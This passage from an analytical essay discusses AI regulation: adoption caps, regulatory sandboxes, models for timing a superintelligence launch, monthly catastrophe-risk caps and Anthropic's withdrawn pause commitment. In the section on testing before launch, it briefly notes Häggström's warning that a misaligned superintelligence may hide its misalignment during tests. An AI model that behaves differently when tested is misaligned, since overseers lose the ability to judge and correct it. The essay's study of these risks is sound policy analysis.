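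The model also assumes that the firm and the regulator begin with the same belief, and that any later difference comes from information. Guerreiro and colleagues allow them to disagree, as leading AI researchers do. A tax on harm then works badly, because a developer that is sure its product is safe does not expect to pay much, and the regulator cannot see how sure it is. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial on a limited group of users, and after a trial choose between general release and withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, but it again has to rely on its own view of the risk.

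The regulator also needs the power to enforce the cap. It must decide what to measure, such as computing power, the number of users or the tasks AI may perform, and detect firms that exceed the limit. The model has one firm, whereas a real regulator would have to divide a cap among competitors, some of them abroad. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide what the limit should be, who sets it and how it is enforced.

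The assumption that nobody can scale a technology back fits published weights and widely shared knowledge. It fits hosted models less well, since Anthropic was able to withdraw one. For uses that a government can reverse, a cap that only rises is too cautious, and Gans's argument for trying the technology is stronger.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that governments should impose a limit now. As of June 2026, they consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful AI systems premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Several years without a catastrophe also produce weak optimism, so a regulator should ask how likely those years would have been if the danger were real.

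### Whether sandboxes teach regulators anything

A cap that changes with the evidence depends on the quality of the evidence the regulator receives. Governments have mainly tried to gather this evidence through regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which selected firms test new products on a limited scale under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one, for financial technology, in 2015, and by 2023 there were about 100 around the world.

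In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed the first decade of results and found evidence that sandboxes help the firms that take part, but very little about what regulators learn. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that British firms raised more capital after entering the sandbox. That could mean that the trials reduced uncertainty about the firms, or merely that investors treated admission as an endorsement. Neither explanation shows that regulators wrote better rules afterwards.

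Allen, a longstanding critic of sandboxes, gives several reasons to expect limited lessons from them. Firms volunteer, so regulators do not observe firms that already comply with the law or that insist it does not apply to them. Regulators who have chosen a firm and helped it may come to share its view of the risks and want it to succeed. They may also be reluctant to tell other authorities bad news about it.

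Canada's regulation of cryptocurrency trading platforms supports some of these worries. Allen cites research by Doug Sarro, who found that regulators mostly acted on risks that resembled familiar securities risks, or waited until consumers had suffered serious and public harm. They also kept special arrangements in place long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. If this is typical, sandboxes are least useful for discovering new kinds of harm, which is the main thing an AI regulator would want from them.

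A 2019 report from a United Nations office and a Cambridge University research centre concluded that regulators could settle most questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. If so, in the terms of the economists' models, much of what regulators wanted to know did not have to come from use. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would require. Offices that advise firms and ask them about their products might teach regulators as much for less money.

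Utah provides better evidence that a sandbox can inform a law. The first sandbox agreement made by the state's AI office covered a mental health chatbot for students. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that this agreement and discussions among interested groups helped shape a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work*, the law strengthens protection for users' personal data, restricts targeted advertising and gives some legal protection to companies that develop the chatbots responsibly.

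It is hard to tell how much the trial itself contributed. The University of Utah's SCI Institute describes a statewide review that consulted clinicians, patients, technologists and regulators, and people could have identified the problems with personal data and advertising without watching a chatbot in use. Utah does at least have a way to pass on what it learns, because the legislature requires the office to report the programme's findings and outcomes to a committee every year.

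The European Union planned a much larger experiment under its AI Act, which requires member states to set up AI sandboxes and national authorities to report each year on incidents, good practice and lessons learned. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act but remain liable for harm to others. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators provisionally agreed to move the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027.

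*Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* argues that sandboxes should be judged mainly by how well they help policymakers understand a technology. European authorities could make it possible to judge them this way by recording, before each trial, which rule is in doubt and what result would justify changing it. Otherwise, their annual reports will probably resemble the evidence from finance, which has plenty of detail on how firms performed but little that would help a regulator decide whether to raise a cap.

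## How long to wait before launching superintelligence

The models of adoption in the last section assume that society survives its mistakes. That assumption might not hold for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If a superintelligence turned against people, there might be nobody left to switch it off. But about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and those deaths are permanent too. A veto on irreversible choices would therefore rule out both launching and waiting.

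A 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs that danger against the deaths that delay would allow. It is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI because they expect it to kill everyone. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

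### Launching now or never

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, an approach that philosophers call person-affecting. On average, these people have about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching if

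(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *p* is below 97 percent. The threshold is high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If the launch added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. A patient who would accept a 90 percent risk of dying in surgery over having no operation should still wait if a much better surgeon will be available next year.

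### Waiting while the risk falls

Bostrom's main models therefore let the risk fall as researchers learn to make AI safer. A simplified version shows the trade-off. People benefit only if they live until the launch and the launch goes well. Each year of waiting costs the lives of a share *m* of them, but it also improves the odds for everyone else. It is worth continuing to wait as long as

yearly fall in p ÷ (1 − p) > m

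An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. In the first year it falls by 5 percentage points. Dividing that by the chance of a safe launch, 0.5, gives 10 percent, which is four times the death rate, so waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk reaches 20 percent and is falling by 2 points a year. Dividing that by the chance of a safe launch, now 0.8, gives 2.5 percent, which equals the death rate, so this is the time to launch.

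The condition leaves out the years people live while they wait, any deaths after a successful launch, and how people value different years of life. The table adds these in turn, using Bostrom's formulas and the same starting point.

| What the model counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of living to see a successful launch | 8.7 years | 20% |
| All years of life, before and after the launch | 9.4 years | 19% |
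| The same, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, with life after the launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with a mild dislike of gambling with years of life | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting favours a longer wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring. The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose with each year of delay.

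The speed of safety progress matters more than any of these refinements. With all years counted equally and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is about four years if the risk halves every year. If the risk falls by only 1 percent of its current level each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, despite a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because too many people would die before the risk fell much. Bostrom's tables show the same pattern. Most waits are under ten years, and long ones appear only when the starting risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

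The constant death rate in Bostrom's model makes its launch date too early. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population, less than a third of the model's 2.5 percent. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the simple condition for launching is met when the risk reaches 7 percent, after about 19 years. The best wait is probably between 9 and 19 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

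Disagreement about the starting risk makes an even larger difference. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone who puts it at 5 percent today should launch now, while someone who puts it at 95 percent should wait about 15 years.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build a superintelligence, then pause before deploying it fully. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow later as they ran out of easy problems.

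Suppose the risk is 30 percent when the system is ready, and a year of study halves it. The chance of success rises from 70 to 85 percent, which easily justifies waiting a year at an annual death rate of 2.5 percent. If progress then slows to 5 percent a year, a second year would lower the risk by only 0.75 points, too little to justify another year of deaths. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of them, it is also best to speed up the stage before the system is ready, so that rapid safety progress starts sooner.

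A late pause also allows for tests. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or 80 percent, for an average of 42.5 percent. Passing one test lowers the estimate to 18 percent, and failing it raises the estimate to 76 percent. The developer should therefore decide in advance how to respond to each result instead of fixing a launch date. This is ordinary option value, and Bostrom stresses that it depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the tests. The system must also behave in a test as it would afterwards. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, may hide its misalignment.

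Bostrom does not conclude that governments should impose a pause, because a badly run one could do more harm than good. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. Work might move to secret programmes or to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could advance dangerously fast once it ended. The authority needed to enforce a pause could become oppressive.

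A pause might also never end. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own good reasons to wait a few more decades. The Golden Rice model had a similar flaw, because a series of short, reasonable delays could add up to an indefinite one.

He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors for extra safety work. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of the dangers above. A strict international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere.

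### Future generations

The most important objection is that human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. Bostrom himself made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the future could last for billions. In his new paper, he leaves this view for later work.

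Counting future people does not justify waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. In the simple condition, the yearly chance of such a catastrophe replaces the death rate. If that chance is 0.1 percent, and the risk from AI again starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 37 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 1 percent.

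Even limited concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting 9.4 years gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. Giving up a tenth of it would let them wait almost 20 years and reduce the risk of extinction from 19 to 6 percent. Many parents would probably accept that trade for their children and grandchildren. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people also want their ageing parents to live, but his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

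### Consent

Häggström agrees that a well-behaved superintelligence would probably extend lives enormously. He objects that most people do not have the preferences the model assumes, and would think it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He therefore wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, but does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

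The comparison with surgery strengthens his point. Surgery puts one patient at risk, and that patient can refuse, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk at once. Bostrom could reply that people who are dying have not consented to wait either. But waiting leaves them with roughly the life they already expected, while a launch could kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

No single launch date would suit everyone. If the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with a 10 percent yearly chance of dying should want to launch immediately. Someone with a 0.5 percent chance should want to wait about 22 years, if that chance stayed the same. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain most from an early launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would make the best date earlier. That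 is a reason to ask them when they would want to launch, since many may care more about their families than about their own odds of survival.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

### The assumed benefits

The 97 percent threshold also depends on everyone receiving the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy after the launch would be about 54 years, and the threshold would fall to 25 percent. Death is also the worst possible outcome in the model, although a superintelligence could help a small group dominate everyone else permanently.

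Average life expectancy can also rise even if most people die. Bostrom notes that *p* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The test would then approve a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people, because the survivors' 1,400 years would raise the average to 56. Few people would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy is the wrong measure for such choices.

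Ordinary medical research may lengthen lives without superintelligence. If it cut the death rate to 0.25 percent a year, the simple condition would imply waiting about 29 years, until the risk was below 3 percent. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify much longer delays, but he does not estimate how likely such treatments are. People who want to save lives without risking extinction therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing now.

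### Promising a limit on both risk and delay

All of these waiting times depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this rate, and considers two promises. The first is a cap on each month's risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline for each stage of development, so that a rival does not overtake the leading lab.

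In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that can do all its programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The regulator allows 12 months of delay, which gives the lab 30 months. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the lab needs to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's central value for the productivity of safety research, a lab that devotes all its computing power to that research halves the danger every 2.9 months and finishes in about 17. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, 30 months is too short, and no rule can satisfy both the cap on danger and the limit on delay.

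Gan's main plan begins with a year in which the lab does only safety research. The lab then develops its models on the original schedule, a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then development needs only an eighth of that power instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for safety. The plan fulfills both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 percent of its central value.

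| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it works | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds the cap | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing on safety | 69% of the central value | 8% | 13% |
| The cheapest plan if research is known to reach the central value | 100% of the central value | 8% | 4.1% |

The table gives the risk at the lowest productivity for which each plan works, and at the central value for full speed. The plan with the 13 percent loss would give customers nothing for the first 30 months. The third plan also gives them nothing while the lab does only safety research, but that lasts 7.5 months, and afterwards they get about 39 percent of the computing power. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be very valuable, because it could allow the lab to follow the third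 plan instead of the second.

These figures rest on judgments, not measurements. Gan took the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group offered its 75 percent risk "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. In the same example, regulation cuts the risk to around 40 percent, and Gan set the central productivity so that a year's pause would have this effect. He notes that AI researchers surveyed have put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. His results about which promises are possible hold whatever the starting risk is, but the 8 percent figure depends on it.

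The scenario's monthly risk cap, about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, is also weaker than it sounds. If all three stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The plans have a much lower total risk because they stay far below the cap for most of that time.

Gan's results only partly support Bostrom's advice to pause late. In the main scenario, a year's pause for safety research is most useful right at the start, where it cuts the risk by 60 points. A later start is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and lessons from weaker models lose much of their value. When Gan assumes both, the best time to pause is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only 3 points more than pausing immediately. Gan and Bostrom disagree less than these results suggest,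 because Gan's scenarios start late, with an AI that can do all of a lab's programming. AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom that extra time is most useful near the end of development, when more capable AI systems can help with the safety work.

Gan also questions the worry about fast progress after a pause. In his model, a pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the lab afterwards moves through the dangerous stages more quickly. This would not hold if faster progress made each step more dangerous, as Bostrom fears.

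### Whether a pause can be undone

A lab that pauses can't recover the lead it loses, even though it can restart its computers the next day. A pause is therefore less reversible than it seems when compared with a launch. According to Gan, AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

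Rivalry can turn a sensible delay into a mistake. Suppose a lab's system has a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, which a year's delay would reduce to 27 percent, and 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes during that year. Launching now gives each person a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, and waiting a year gives 0.975 × 73, or about 71 percent. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a careless rival will launch first, with a risk of 60 percent. Waiting then gives about 69.6 percent, so the lab should launch now. If the rival were as careful as the lab, waiting would still be better. An agreement that makes rivals safer can therefore be worth more to a lab than a longer lead.

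Anthropic changed its policy on pausing because of this problem. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a list of strong safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

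The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the American government had become less interested in regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

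Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The first promise is close to the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, but the delay may be short. In early 2026, Bostrom thought any developer's lead was a few months, and even Gan's least demanding plan requires a delay of 7.5 months.

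In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but it is no longer obliged to. That makes its policy more flexible, but a pledge to pause is useful to other people mainly because it is hard to withdraw. A competitor may be willing to slow down if it trusts Anthropic to do the same, but it has less reason to if Anthropic's board can change the policy. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard safety pledges from any AI lab as worthless.

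The company's reasoning about competitors could be correct, as the example above shows. But a pledge that lasts only until competition becomes intense would fail when it was most needed. A law or treaty could also bind rivals and would be harder to withdraw, though that would be a drawback if the pause turned out to be a mistake.

Governments can prepare for a pause without starting one. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement, which it says would create option value. Preparing would sacrifice little compared with a pause, and it would reduce the risk that a rival cheats. It has to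 begin early, because a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may have only months to negotiate.
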